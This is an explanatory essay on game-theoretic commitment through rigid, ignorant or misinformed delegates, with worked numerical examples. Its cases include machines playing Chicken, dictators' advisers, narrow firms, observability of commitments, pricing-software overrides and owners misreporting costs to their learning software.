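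Fortnow and Whang call strategies of that kind "vengeful". Suppose one machine punishes forever anyone who defects in the first round, and another punishes forever anyone who cooperates in it. An opponent who doesn't know which machine he faces has no safe first move, so he has no dominant strategy for the weaker player to exploit. Fortnow and Whang recover part of the result by allowing the unlimited player a "grace period". They ignore any damage he does while he is still learning, and ask only whether he plays as well as possible afterwards.

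Learning can take an impractically long time, though. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until the opponent happens to play one particular sequence of moves. With 21 states, such a machine could keep defecting for more than a million rounds. A blackmailer would gain little from it, because the victim would probably never discover what he was supposed to do. This favours very simple machines, such as the one that always drives straight, because an opponent can guess after a few rounds what he has to do.

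The result also becomes less reliable as the weaker player becomes more capable. Fortnow and Whang show that if he can use any program that runs reasonably fast, then in the Prisoner's Dilemma there is one to which no computer could reliably find even a nearly best response, with or without a grace period. A player who uses it could no longer assume that a clever opponent would learn it and adapt.

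Forgetfulness may not bring the same advantage. A machine in Chicken drives straight because it has no other action, whereas a forgetful driver still chooses in each round and will want to swerve if she thinks the other driver is going straight. Later work on bounded memory studied a player who forgets part of the game's history but otherwise does what is best for her at every point. The tyranny of the weak disappeared when this player faced a fully rational opponent in a repeated coordination game. Gilboa and Samet's weaker player benefits as much from being unable to reconsider as from being simple.

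### When rigidity gets a player exploited

In zero-sum games, a cleverer opponent will exploit a machine that he can predict. Gilboa and Samet show that, whichever finite machine the weaker player picks, the unlimited player can push the machine's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most it could guarantee itself against any opponent.

In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Players who choose at random break even on average. But a finite automaton follows a fixed rule, so an opponent who has worked it out wins every round. The machine has nothing to offer or withhold as blackmail, because he can win exactly one point by predicting whichever side it shows.

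A modest disadvantage does much less harm. Ben-Porath studied zero-sum games in which both sides use machines, and the side with the smaller machine can pick it at random. He found that the other side gains only if its machine has roughly exponentially more states. If it has only the square or cube of the smaller machine's number of states, its advantage vanishes as both machines grow.

In Chicken, a machine that always drives straight is safe from exploitation, because even an opponent who understands it perfectly can't get more than 1. A machine that always swerves is just as simple but would let the opponent get 4. The weaker player therefore needs some skill to choose the right limitation. Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and assumes that players can consider every strategy simple enough for their machines. A player who was also bad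 at choosing machines would have no reason to expect his weakness to give him an advantage.

The bigger danger for a rigid driver in Chicken is meeting another driver who can't swerve. Suppose two adaptable drivers both swerve and get 3 each. When an adaptable driver meets a rigid one, the adaptable driver swerves and gets 1, while the rigid driver gets 4. Two rigid drivers crash and get 0. If the chance of meeting a rigid opponent is r, a rigid driver gets 4 × (1 − r) on average and an adaptable driver gets 3 − 2r, so rigidity is better when r is below one half. If a crash gave each driver −20 instead of 0, rigidity would be better only when r was below about 4.5 per cent.

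### An adviser who cannot judge a plot

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a ruler might want a less competent adviser to reduce the risk of betrayal, rather than to intimidate a rival. An adviser who understands the situation well can tell which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, so he knows when betrayal is worth the risk. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

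The steps are easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. The ruler appoints an able adviser or a mediocre one. The able one's ordinary work is worth 2 more to him.
2. A plotter may approach the adviser. In 40 per cent of cases the plot is strong, which means that it will succeed if the adviser joins. A weak plot fails even with his help, and every plot fails without it.
3. The adviser judges the plot as well as he can, and then joins or stays loyal.
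4. If a plot succeeds, the ruler loses 20 and the adviser gains 6. If the adviser has joined a plot that fails, the ruler punishes him, which costs him 10.

A mediocre adviser, who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, would expect 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 10 = −3.6 from joining, so he stays loyal. An able adviser, who can always tell, joins the strong plots and turns down the weak ones, so the ruler loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average each time a plotter approaches. The ruler is better off with the mediocre adviser if the chance of an approach is above one in four, and with the able one if it is lower.

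An adviser can be fairly competent and still be loyal. Suppose he judges a plot's strength correctly 70 per cent of the time. When he thinks a plot is strong, there is a 61 per cent chance that he is right. Joining is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 62.5 per cent, so he remains loyal. At 75 per cent accuracy, his chance of being right about a strong plot rises to 67 per cent and he joins. If the punishment were 30 instead of 10, the ruler could safely employ an adviser with an accuracy of up to about 88 per cent. But no punishment deters an adviser who is certain that the plot will succeed.

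As in the envelope game, ignorance helps only over a limited range. If more than 62.5 per cent of plots were strong, even an adviser who couldn't tell strong plots from weak ones would join all of them. The ruler would then fall to the same plots whichever adviser he had, so he might as well have the able one.

The mediocre adviser must also know that his judgement is poor. Suppose his guesses are no better than a coin toss but he trusts them completely. He then joins half of all plots, and the ruler falls in 20 per cent of all plots. This is better for the ruler than the 40 per cent with a perfect judge, but much worse than with an adviser who knows his limits and never joins. Strong plotters will also try to prove their strength, perhaps by naming the generals on their side. An adviser who lacked only the facts would then know enough to betray the ruler, so the ruler is safer with one who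 could not tell from the list whether the plot was strong.

Incompetence does harm even if it guarantees loyalty. In the example, the able adviser is worth only 2 more. If he were worth more than 8, because he prevented famines or noticed plots that didn't need his help, the ruler should appoint him even if a plotter were sure to approach him. The argument therefore suits posts where the holder could bring down the ruler but ordinary mistakes do little harm, and it is much weaker for someone running a war.

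There is little evidence that rulers reason this way. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two authors calls it a "toy model" and says such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. Rulers may also have mediocre courts because they enjoy flattery or because able people refuse to work for them.

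Less able people may also be loyal because they have worse options elsewhere. In Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. He has more reason to keep the dictator in power if nobody else would give him such a good job. Egorov and Sonin explain the same pattern by the ability to judge plots, so showing that insecure rulers appoint mediocre people would not be enough to confirm their account. The two explanations differ on a brilliant engineer with no feel for politics. He would be a safe appointment if the danger comes from the ability to judge plots, but a risky one if it comes from how well he could do under somebody else.

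### A firm that cannot use anyone else's ideas

Employers can also be tempted to let their employees down. Rotemberg and Saloner (1994), in *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies*, argue that a firm can motivate its employees better if it cannot pursue too many lines of business. The 1990 working paper version opens with A&P, the largest grocery chain in the United States until the late 1960s. A&P declined to sell non-food goods even though, as one of its divisional presidents admitted, they had higher profit margins.

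Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee can search for a way to improve his firm's main business. Searching costs him 40 and succeeds half the time, and a successful idea is worth 100. The firm can't measure his effort, so it promises a bonus of 80 if it uses his idea. On average, this just covers his cost. The firm keeps 20 from each successful idea, an average of 10 per search.

Now the firm adds a second business, which earns 1 on average. One time in four, an employee there also has an idea that would be worth 30 in the main business if used instead of the first employee's. If both ideas are available, the firm makes 100 − 80 = 20 by using the first employee's and 30 by using the other, which requires no bonus. It therefore uses the worse idea. The first employee can foresee this. His chance of a bonus falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, so searching is worth only 30 to him. To motivate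 him again, the firm would have to promise a bonus of about 107, but he knows it would never pay that for an idea worth 100. He stops searching, and the firm earns 1 + 0.25 × 30 = 8.5, less than it earned without the second business.

If the firm could bind itself to use the better idea, it would do best with both businesses and earn 14.75. It could also promise the first employee a bonus whichever idea it used, but somebody would have to enforce that promise. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that his co-workers enforce the firm's promises but can see only whether it has adopted the project he was working on.

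Renegotiation does not give him enough reason to search either. When both ideas are available, the firm can offer him a token sum for his, and he will accept because he would otherwise get nothing. The firm then uses the better idea, but he earns too little to have made the search worthwhile.

The firm gains from staying narrow only if the borrowed idea is worth between 20 and 36. Below 20, the firm would rather use its own employee's idea and pay the bonus. Above 36, the borrowed ideas bring in enough to make up for the employee's lost effort.

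A narrow firm could still look for substitutes elsewhere, so its promise isn't automatically credible. Rotemberg and Saloner answer that outsiders don't work with the firm's particular assets and are less likely to find ideas that suit them. A manager who runs the second business has to study its new ideas anyway, and so learns where else they might be useful. A broad firm could create the same ignorance by keeping the managers of one business from learning what the other is doing, if its employees believed the barrier would hold.

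The objection about incompetence is weaker against the narrow firm than against the mediocre adviser, because the narrow firm can be as good as anyone at its main business. Its disadvantage is that it misses opportunities. Intel tried hard to suppress its own development of a newer type of processor, RISC, but entered that market once others had shown that it was viable. A firm that doesn't depend on its employees' ideas has no reason to give up such opportunities. Indian Head Mills, a textile company that was proud of its breadth, bought nearly bankrupt firms, closed much of what they owned and ran the profitable remainder.

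Rotemberg and Saloner report that studies of diversified companies have reached mixed results, although companies that expand into unrelated businesses tend to have lower profits and share prices. This fits their theory, but poor managers may also diversify because they cannot succeed in their own industry. One company provides a more direct hint. It renovated an ageing plant when it could have bought another firm, even though the renovation fell well short of the company's usual standard for investments. One insider explained that managers there disliked acquisitions because all they got was newcomers who would compete with them for resources.

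## What must rivals see, and what must the principal be unable to undo?

Rotemberg and Saloner's narrow firm motivates its employees only if they can see that it is narrow and expect it to stay that way. Commitment through ignorance or a limited delegate likewise works only if the other side can observe the limit, the principal can't lift it quietly, and the other side is still free to adjust.

In the internet auction, for example, if the rival had already submitted a bid, the small company would only lose money by refusing to read the agency's report.

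### Looking in secret

If the small company can read the report in secret, it will, so its rival bids low and each company gets 1. Promising not to read it would not help, because a company that intended to read it would make the same promise. In the envelope game at p = 0.4, a helper who can look unseen will look, so the partner leaves and both get 0. With a visibly sealed envelope, they would have got 1.4 and 2.

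The large company doesn't have to catch every reader, though. Suppose reading the report leaves traces that the large company finds with probability d, and that a company that hasn't read it never leaves any. The large company bids low if it finds traces and high if it doesn't. The small company then earns 3 − 2d on average if it reads in secret and 2 if it doesn't read, so it stays ignorant if the chance of discovery is at least one half. This works because any trace the large company finds is proof that the small company read the report.

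### When the view is slightly blurred

False alarms cause more trouble. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even a slight chance that the second player sees the first player's move incorrectly can eliminate the first player's advantage. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. Both play S in the first-mover outcome and C if they choose at the same time. The leader's payoff comes first.

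| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, he plays C, because it earns him 1 more whatever she does. Her best reply is C, and each gets 4. If she sees his action before choosing, her best reply is to copy it. He therefore plays S and gets 5, while she gets 2.

Now suppose she sees his action correctly 99 times in 100 and sees the wrong one otherwise. If she is certain that he will play S, she will dismiss any sign of C as an error and play S anyway. But he could then play C and get 6, so she cannot be certain that he will play S. If neither player randomizes, there is only one equilibrium. He plays C, and she plays C whatever she sees, because she already knows what he will do.

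This gives the follower 4 instead of 2, so she has no reason to want a clearer view. *The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar result for a follower who sees perfectly but has to pay a little to look. It shows that in many standard games even a small cost makes the leader's commitment worthless, because a follower who is sure what she would find won't pay to check.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomize. In one such equilibrium of his example, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time and C otherwise. A sign of C is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower is indifferent between believing it and ignoring it. If she believes it about 51 per cent of the time, the leader is also indifferent between S and C. He earns about 4.99, almost as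 much as he would if she saw his move perfectly.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time. At exactly three-quarters, the leader still earns 4.5, but if the signal is slightly less accurate, only the equilibrium worth 4 remains. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with more players, at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation also approximately survives a little noise, provided the payoffs contain no special coincidences.

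Ordinary doubt about the leader can make the follower take her signal seriously, even if he never cheats. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that he is unable to play S. Such leaders are more common than errors in the signal, so a follower who sees C should believe it. A leader who can play S then does so every time, because it earns him 4.98 and C would earn him 4.02. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* examines this combination of noise and uncertainty about the leader.

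The theory does not determine which equilibrium people will reach, so Huck and Müller tested a similar game on 120 students in Berlin in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998). They ran three versions with 20 pairs each, and no one played the same opponent twice.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing S in round 1 | Leaders playing S in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
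| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10 per cent noise, the leader's advantage returned as the players gained experience, although the first round looks like support for Bagwell. Over the five rounds, followers mostly took the signal at face value, playing S after 49 of 52 signals of S and C after 41 of 48 signals of C. A leader who faces such followers does best to play S. Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders whose actions were always visible drifted away from S because they were bored. The samples are small, but they suggest that a little noise in the signal is a minor problem in practice. The possibility of looking in secret is a much bigger problem, because the other side then sees nothing.

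### Instructions that outsiders cannot see

Schelling's directors authorise their agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house. They could also give him a second letter, to open if the seller refuses, that allows him to pay $19,000. A seller who can't rule out such a letter has little reason to accept $16,000.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract outsiders never see cannot commit the principal and delegate when everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the delegate, and when the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

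To see why secrecy matters, suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If both maximize profit, each makes 3 units and earns 9. Now suppose one owner pays her manager a tiny share of sales revenue, so he ignores production costs. He makes 5 units, the rival cuts back to 2, and the owner earns 10.

This works if the rival can see the contract. Suppose he can't, but makes 2 units because he expects the manager to make 5. The owner then earns more by paying the manager for profit instead: the manager makes 3.5 units and the owner earns 12.25. The rival can foresee this, so he makes 3 units and the owner is back to earning 9.

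Katz also found an exception. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate the delegate or share risk with him may also work as a commitment. Suppose paying the manager by sales is also the only way to get him to look after customers, which is worth 3 to the owner. Switching to profit-based pay would gain her 2.25 and lose her 3, so she keeps the sales-based contract. The rival can work this out without seeing the contract. Katz thought that his conditions for secret contracts to be useless would typically not hold, so such exceptions may be common. But they depend on the rival knowing a lot about the owner's problems with her staff.

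### Renegotiation and who is ignorant

Even a public contract may be renegotiated. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considered an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. If the firm and the workers know the same facts, they will renegotiate as soon as the competitor enters, so the contract is useless. But if one of them has private information, they may be unable to agree on lower output, and the threat of high output can survive.

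Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract obliges the firm to keep all its workers and so maintain its output. A competitor that enters will gain 5 if the firm cuts output and lose 6 if it doesn't. Cutting output after entry would be worth 10 to the firm, but it would first have to pay the workers to consent. Losing their jobs would cost them 4 or 9, with equal probability.

| Who knows the workers' loss | What the firm offers them | Chance that it cuts output | Competitor's average payoff from entering |
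|---|---|---|---|
| The firm and the workers | 4 or 9, to match the loss | 100% | 5 |
| Only the workers | 4 | 50% | −0.5 |
| Neither | 6.5, the average loss | 100% | 5 |

When only the workers know their loss, the firm can offer 9, which they always accept and which leaves it with 1. Or it can offer 4, which they accept half the time and which leaves it with 3 on average. It offers 4, so output stays high half the time, which is enough to keep the competitor out. If the workers don't know their loss either, they accept 6.5, the firm always cuts output, and the competitor enters.

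The commitment therefore holds in this example because the workers know something the firm doesn't. If they had no private information, the two sides could easily agree to undo the contract. In the auction, by contrast, the small company didn't need a contract to keep it from investing, because its ignorance already made not investing its best choice. Keeping a delegate uninformed can help if it removes his reason to give in. But if the commitment depends on a contract that the principal will later want to change, it helps if the delegate knows something she doesn't.

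The firm's ignorance reliably protects the contract only if the firm has time for just one offer. If the workers refuse an offer of 4, the firm learns that their loss is 9, and it would gain 1 by returning with a higher offer. Workers whose loss is only 4 would then have reason to refuse the first offer too.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied competing pairs of principals and delegates who announce contracts publicly but can renegotiate them in secret. There too, private information inside a pair can preserve some of the contract's effect on outsiders. *Commitment without Reputation* works out more generally which contracts survive renegotiation. In two-stage games where outsiders can see the contract, it finds that the second mover can get the best payoff any such contract allows.

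### When a manager can overrule the software

A firm can also delegate to pricing software, but Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues note that such systems are typically not fully autonomous and that managers can often override them. Few theories allow for overrides. One that does, according to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* by Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), is a 2024 model by Matthew Leisten. In Normann and colleagues' own experiment, people adopted pricing software more readily when they could override it. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, group Leisten's model with others in which software commits a firm to a strategy without making the firm faster than its rivals.

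Bagwell's game can illustrate how an override might weaken such a commitment. Suppose the leader's software visibly plays S and the follower replies, but a manager can then switch the leader's action to C. Switching raises the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower has done, so the manager will switch if an override has no drawbacks. The follower expects this and plays C, and the leader gets 4, the same as without the software. The software commits the leader only if an override has drawbacks that at least offset the gain of 1, perhaps delays or the manager's need to justify it to his superiors.

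A limited power to override can be better for the firm than none. Suppose the manager can intervene with probability m, and the follower knows m but not whether he can intervene this time. She plays S if m is below one half. The leader then gets 5 when the manager can't intervene and 6 when he can, an average of 5 + m. At m = 0.4 this is 5.4, compared with 5 from an unbreakable commitment. At m = 0.6 the follower plays C, and the leader can get at most 4. Similarly, a little monitoring helped Crémer's employer, but slightly more would have hurt her. Brown and MacKay also treat commitment as a matter of degree, measured by the chance that a firm can update its algorithm in each period.

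The manager's right to stop malfunctioning software need not weaken the commitment, as long as he can't use it whenever he would prefer a different price. Rivals may find it hard to tell whether his right is limited in this way, and the same could be true of human oversight of other AI systems.

### When nobody can tell how firmly a principal is bound

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a principal who privately knows how strongly she will be tempted to break her word. She offers a contract, the other party acts, and she then keeps the contract or breaks it. Li proves that, under a standard restriction on beliefs, every principal does only as well as she would if everyone knew her to be the least reliable kind.

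Li's main example is a borrower who offers an interest rate r to a lender, who then decides how much to lend.

- Lending an amount i costs the lender i + i²/2 and brings the borrower 2i.
- The borrower owes i + ri. If she defaults, a court gives the lender her assets instead.
- A lender who is sure of repayment does best to lend i = r, which leaves the borrower with r − r².

The borrower would like to offer a rate of 0.5, which would earn her 0.25. She would then owe 0.75, so her promise is credible only if her assets are worth at least that much. If the lender knows that her assets are worth only 0.1, the highest rate she can credibly offer is about 0.09, which earns her about 0.083.

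Now suppose the lender can't see the borrower's assets, but knows that 80 per cent of borrowers are strong, with assets of at least 0.75, and the rest are weak, with assets of 0.1. In one equilibrium, both kinds offer a rate of 0.5. The lender allows for the risk of default and lends 0.2. A strong borrower repays 0.3 and earns 0.1, while a weak one defaults, loses her assets and earns 0.3.

But a strong borrower could offer a rate just below 0.2. If this convinced the lender that she would repay, he would lend almost 0.2, and she would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower could only lose by making the same offer, because the loan would be slightly smaller and a lower rate is no use to someone who won't pay the interest anyway. The lender should therefore conclude that the offer came from a strong borrower. This reasoning, known as the Intuitive Criterion, rules out the equilibrium in which both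 kinds offer 0.5.

Strong borrowers can't settle on the new offer either. If they alone made it, the lender would recognise weak borrowers by their other offers, and weak borrowers would earn at most 0.083. Weak borrowers would do better to copy the strong borrowers' offer and default, which would earn them about 0.3. In the only remaining outcome, everyone offers about 0.09 and repays. A strong borrower then earns 0.083, a third of what she would earn if the lender could see her assets.

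The Intuitive Criterion is a demanding assumption here. Both kinds of borrower and the lender are better off when everyone offers 0.5, and real people may not reason their way out of it. Li's principal also deals with the other party only once and cannot prove how reliable she is. Li acknowledges that earlier work on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion.

The result may not carry over to software with a hidden override either. Suppose 40 per cent of leaders in Bagwell's game have a manager who can intervene, and the follower can't tell which leaders do. She still plays S, so a leader whose software is beyond his control gets the full 5. He has only one way to play S, whereas Li's strong borrower can offer a lower rate that a weak one would not want to copy.

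Where Li's result applies, evidence that most principals are reliable doesn't help unless it rules out the least reliable ones. If an auditor certified that a borrower had assets of at least 0.3, the borrower could credibly offer a rate of about 0.24 and would earn about 0.18. A borrower with much more than 0.3 would get the same terms, because the lender would treat her as the weakest borrower who could have passed the audit.

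## What does a firm gain and lose by sending an agent that cannot react?

A delegate that can't back down in front of a rival also can't respond to news about the market. This is a drawback even if rivals can see the delegate's limits and nobody can undo them. Since the 1980s, economists have weighed the benefit of commitment against the loss of flexibility in models of firms that can act before they know how strong demand will be.

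### One rigid delegate

Suppose two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to produce. The price is A minus their total output, where A measures demand and is equally likely to be 9 or 15. Each firm sends a delegate to choose its output. A flexible delegate learns A before choosing. A rigid one has to choose before anyone knows A and cannot change its output afterwards. Each firm sees which kind of delegate the other has sent, and a flexible delegate also sees a rigid rival's output before choosing its own.

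If both delegates are flexible, each produces A/3 and the price is A/3, so each firm earns A²/9. This profit is 9 when A is 9 and 25 when A is 15, an average of 17.

If only one delegate is rigid and it makes q units, the flexible rival does best by making (A − q)/2, and the price is also (A − q)/2. Since A averages 12, the rigid firm expects to earn q × (12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. When A is 9, the rival makes 1.5 units and the rigid firm earns 9. When A is 15, the rival makes 4.5 units and the rigid firm earns 27. The rigid firm's average profit is 18, which is 1 more than with a flexible delegate. The rival's average profit falls from 17 to 11.25.

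The same steps work for any demand with mean m and variance v (the average squared distance from the mean, which is 9 here):

- Two flexible firms earn (m² + v)/9 each.
- A rigid firm facing a flexible one earns m²/8.
- Its flexible rival earns m²/16 + v/4.

Rigidity is therefore more profitable than flexibility against a flexible rival if m²/8 is more than (m² + v)/9, which simplifies to v < m²/8. In the example, v must be below 18.

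Variance raises a flexible firm's profit because the firm sells more when the price is high and less when it is low. Dewit and Leahy (2006) point out in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* that this makes flexibility valuable even to a firm that doesn't mind risk. If A were always 12, this market would be the same as the earlier one with two manufacturers, where moving first raised a firm's profit from 16 to 18. Moving first therefore adds 2 to the firm's profit here, and losing flexibility reduces it by 1.

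The comparison goes back to Spencer and Brander's *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (1992). According to Ruble's *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (2016), they found that a firm facing this kind of demand prefers to lead as long as uncertainty is not too large.

Once the firm sees demand, it may still regret committing to six units, which is too many if demand is weak and too few if it is very strong. Committing is more profitable than staying flexible only if A turns out to be between 9 and 18. Liu (2005), in *Stackelberg leadership with demand uncertainty*, likewise finds that the first mover keeps its advantage only when demand is in an intermediate range.

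The formulas also assume that demand never falls far enough to make the flexible firm stop producing or the price turn negative. Caron and Lafay (2008), in *How Risk Disciplines Pre-commitment*, let demand follow a bell curve, which has no lower limit. The leader's strategy then depends on the level of risk, but the basic trade-off changes only slightly.

### When both firms do it

If both delegates are rigid, neither can react to the other. Each makes 4 units, the average price is 4, and each firm earns 16. The table lists the first firm's average profit first.

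| First firm's delegate | Rival's delegate is flexible | Rival's delegate is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 17, 17 | 11.25, 18 |
| Rigid | 18, 11.25 | 16, 16 |

A firm earns more with a rigid delegate whatever its rival does. It earns 18 rather than 17 if the rival's delegate is flexible, and 16 rather than 11.25 if the rival's is rigid. Both firms therefore choose rigid delegates and earn 16 each, although they would each earn 17 if both chose flexible ones, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Average output is the same as with two flexible delegates, so the firms lose the ability to adjust without gaining a lead.

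A firm's motive for sending a rigid delegate is mostly defensive. Doing so gains the firm only 1 if the rival stays flexible, but saves it 4.75 if the rival also sends a rigid delegate. Dewit and Leahy find an example of this defensive motive in Ghemawat's 1984 case study of the chemical industry, where a new titanium dioxide plant typically took at least four years to start up. Kerr-McGee announced its own investment before Du Pont had finished expanding, and Du Pont had to revise its plans.

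More uncertainty ends the dilemma. The next table keeps average demand at 12 and raises the variance.

| Variance | Both flexible | Rigid firm facing a flexible one | Flexible firm facing a rigid one | Both rigid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 18 | 11.25 | 16 |
| 24 | 18.7 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| 36 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

When the variance is above 18, a firm no longer gains by being the only one to restrict its delegate. But until the variance reaches 28 (in general, 7m²/36), it still gains by restricting its delegate if its rival does. Either both firms restrict or neither does, and both earn more if neither does. Above 28, a firm does better with a flexible delegate whatever its rival does. Dewit and Leahy (1999), in *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, found the same three ranges for firms that choose when to invest in equipment. They expect firms in the middle range to settle on flexibility,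 which seems plausible if the firms trust each other's judgement, though a firm that fears its rival will restrict has reason to restrict too.

Differences between the firms can also end the dilemma. Dewit and Leahy show that a firm with lower costs stays committed at higher levels of uncertainty. Suppose one firm in the example pays 2 for every unit it makes, and the variance is 20. Then only the lower-cost firm wants a rigid delegate. It earns 24.5, compared with 24 if both were flexible, while its rival's profit falls from 9.3 to 7.25. Size can have a similar effect. *Firm Scale and the Endogenous Timing of Entry* (Sadanand and Sadanand, 1996) presents a model in which a single large firm facing many tiny ones always leads, whereas two equal firms become less likely to enter early as uncertainty grows.

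### Timing, visibility and later changes

In the dilemma, each firm learns what kind of delegate it faces before the rigid ones fix their output. A rigid delegate can then produce 6 units against a flexible rival and only 4 against a rigid one. Suppose instead that rigid delegates fix their output immediately. If the rival has already settled on 4 units, a flexible delegate earns 18.25 on average, more than the 16 a rigid one would earn. The outcome where both firms send rigid delegates is then no longer stable. One firm leads with 6 units, and the other does best to stay flexible and follow.

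Dewit and Leahy's 2006 paper finds a similar contrast for investment. One firm may lead if firms can commit at once to a particular amount. If they first commit only to investing early, and settle the amount after seeing each other's timing, they make the same choice. Restricting delegates could therefore lead to a race to be first, with a winner and a loser, instead of a loss for both.

*Strategic Choice of Quantity Stickiness and Stackelberg Leadership* (Hirokawa and Sasaki, 2001) comes closest to modelling a delegate that cannot react. Its firms sell in two periods and learn the size of the market after the first. A firm that has chosen "sticky" production must keep its output unchanged in the second period, while a flexible firm can adjust. In equilibrium, one firm can be sticky and the other flexible, but only if the first period, when neither firm leads yet, matters enough compared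 with the second.

The restriction also has to be visible. If the flexible rival can see demand but not the rigid delegate's output, it cannot respond to an output of 6, so the rigid delegate does best by making 4. Its owner then earns 16 and the rival earns 18.25, so a hidden restriction only loses the firm money.

Being able to correct an action later is just as damaging. Hirokawa and Sasaki (1998), in *Reexamination of Stackelberg Leadership*, note that arriving first doesn't make a firm a leader if it can still change its action after its rival arrives. In the example, a firm that could freely revise its 6 units once both firms knew A would earn 17 again.

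A delegate that can raise its output but not cut it may do better than either a rigid or a fully flexible one. Suppose A is 8 with probability 0.6 and 18 otherwise, so the variance is 24 and full rigidity doesn't pay. One firm's delegate must make at least 4 units but can make more after learning A. In a weak market, it makes 4, the rival makes 2, and the firm earns 8. In a strong market, the firms each make 6 and earn 36. The first firm averages 19.2, compared with 18.7 if both were fully flexible and 18 if its delegate were rigid. Ruble credits Giovanni Maggi with the general result that a leader able to add capacity later gains by committing to some capacity in advance, provided that costs can never rise high enough to shut down the industry.

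### Giving one's own software false information

A delegate that is free to react can also serve as a commitment if its owner has misinformed it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether people who hand repeated decisions to learning software should tell it the truth.

The software is regret-minimising: over many rounds, its average payoff comes to match or exceed what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a common method that makes an action more likely the higher its payoff would have been so far. He notes that any reasonable learning program will learn the best response to an opponent who never changes. So if a firm's software persistently pursues a mistaken goal, the rival's software will adapt to it.

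In Kolumbus and Nisan's main example, two firms sell at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each unit really costs 1/2 to make. Each firm's owner reports a cost to its software, and the two programs then play against each other for a long time. On average they reach the equilibrium for the reported costs. If the firms report x1 and x2, the first makes (1 + x2 − 2 × x1)/3 units and the second makes (1 + x1 − 2 × x2)/3.

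| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | Actual profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that reports 3/8 makes its software produce too much, which on its own would reduce profit. But the rival's software learns to produce less, so the firm earns exactly what it would by moving first. The rival has the same incentive to misreport. When both owners choose their reports strategically, they both report 2/5 and earn 28 per cent less than if both had been honest. Neither firm can avoid this loss by reporting honestly on its own, because it would earn only about 1/56 against a rival that reports 2/5.

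Some firms gain from this contest. Suppose one firm's true cost is 1/2 and the other's is 0.7. If both report honestly, they earn about 0.054 and 0.001. If the cheaper firm reports 0.4 instead, the price falls to 0.7, so the other firm cannot sell anything at a profit, and the cheaper firm earns 0.06. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in this kind of market honest reporting is an equilibrium only if both firms' true costs are zero or one of them would produce nothing anyway.

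The rival doesn't need to see the false report, because its software responds to what the other software actually produces. This avoids the problem Katz identified with secret contracts. But the owner must leave the false report in place. Once the rival's software has settled on 1/8, the owner could cut output from 1/4 to 3/16 and briefly earn about 1/28 instead of 1/32. If the owner kept correcting its software like this, the rival's software would learn to produce more, and the advantage would disappear.

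Misinforming a delegate can also work better than making it rigid. Take the first market again, but suppose that each unit costs 3 to make and that A is always 3 higher, which leaves all the earlier profits unchanged. One owner tells its flexible software that production is free. If both firms' programs reach the equilibrium for each level of demand, that firm averages 6 units, like the rigid delegate, but produces more when demand is strong, so it earns 19 instead of 18. Uncertainty then no longer protects the firms from the dilemma, because a firm gains 2 if only it misreports, whatever the variance. If both misreport, each earns only about 12.5, compared with 17 if both are honest and 16 if both use rigid delegates.

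The effect also occurs in games that aren't about choosing quantities. In Bagwell's example, a leader's software learns to play C and earns 4 if its owner reports payoffs truthfully. If the owner adds 2 to the reported payoff from S, the software learns to play S, the rival's software copies it, and the owner's true payoff is 5. Kolumbus and Nisan also give a game in which both owners end up better off by misreporting, and a version of Matching Pennies in which each owner gains by misreporting alone but both end up with the payoffs they would have had from reporting truthfully.

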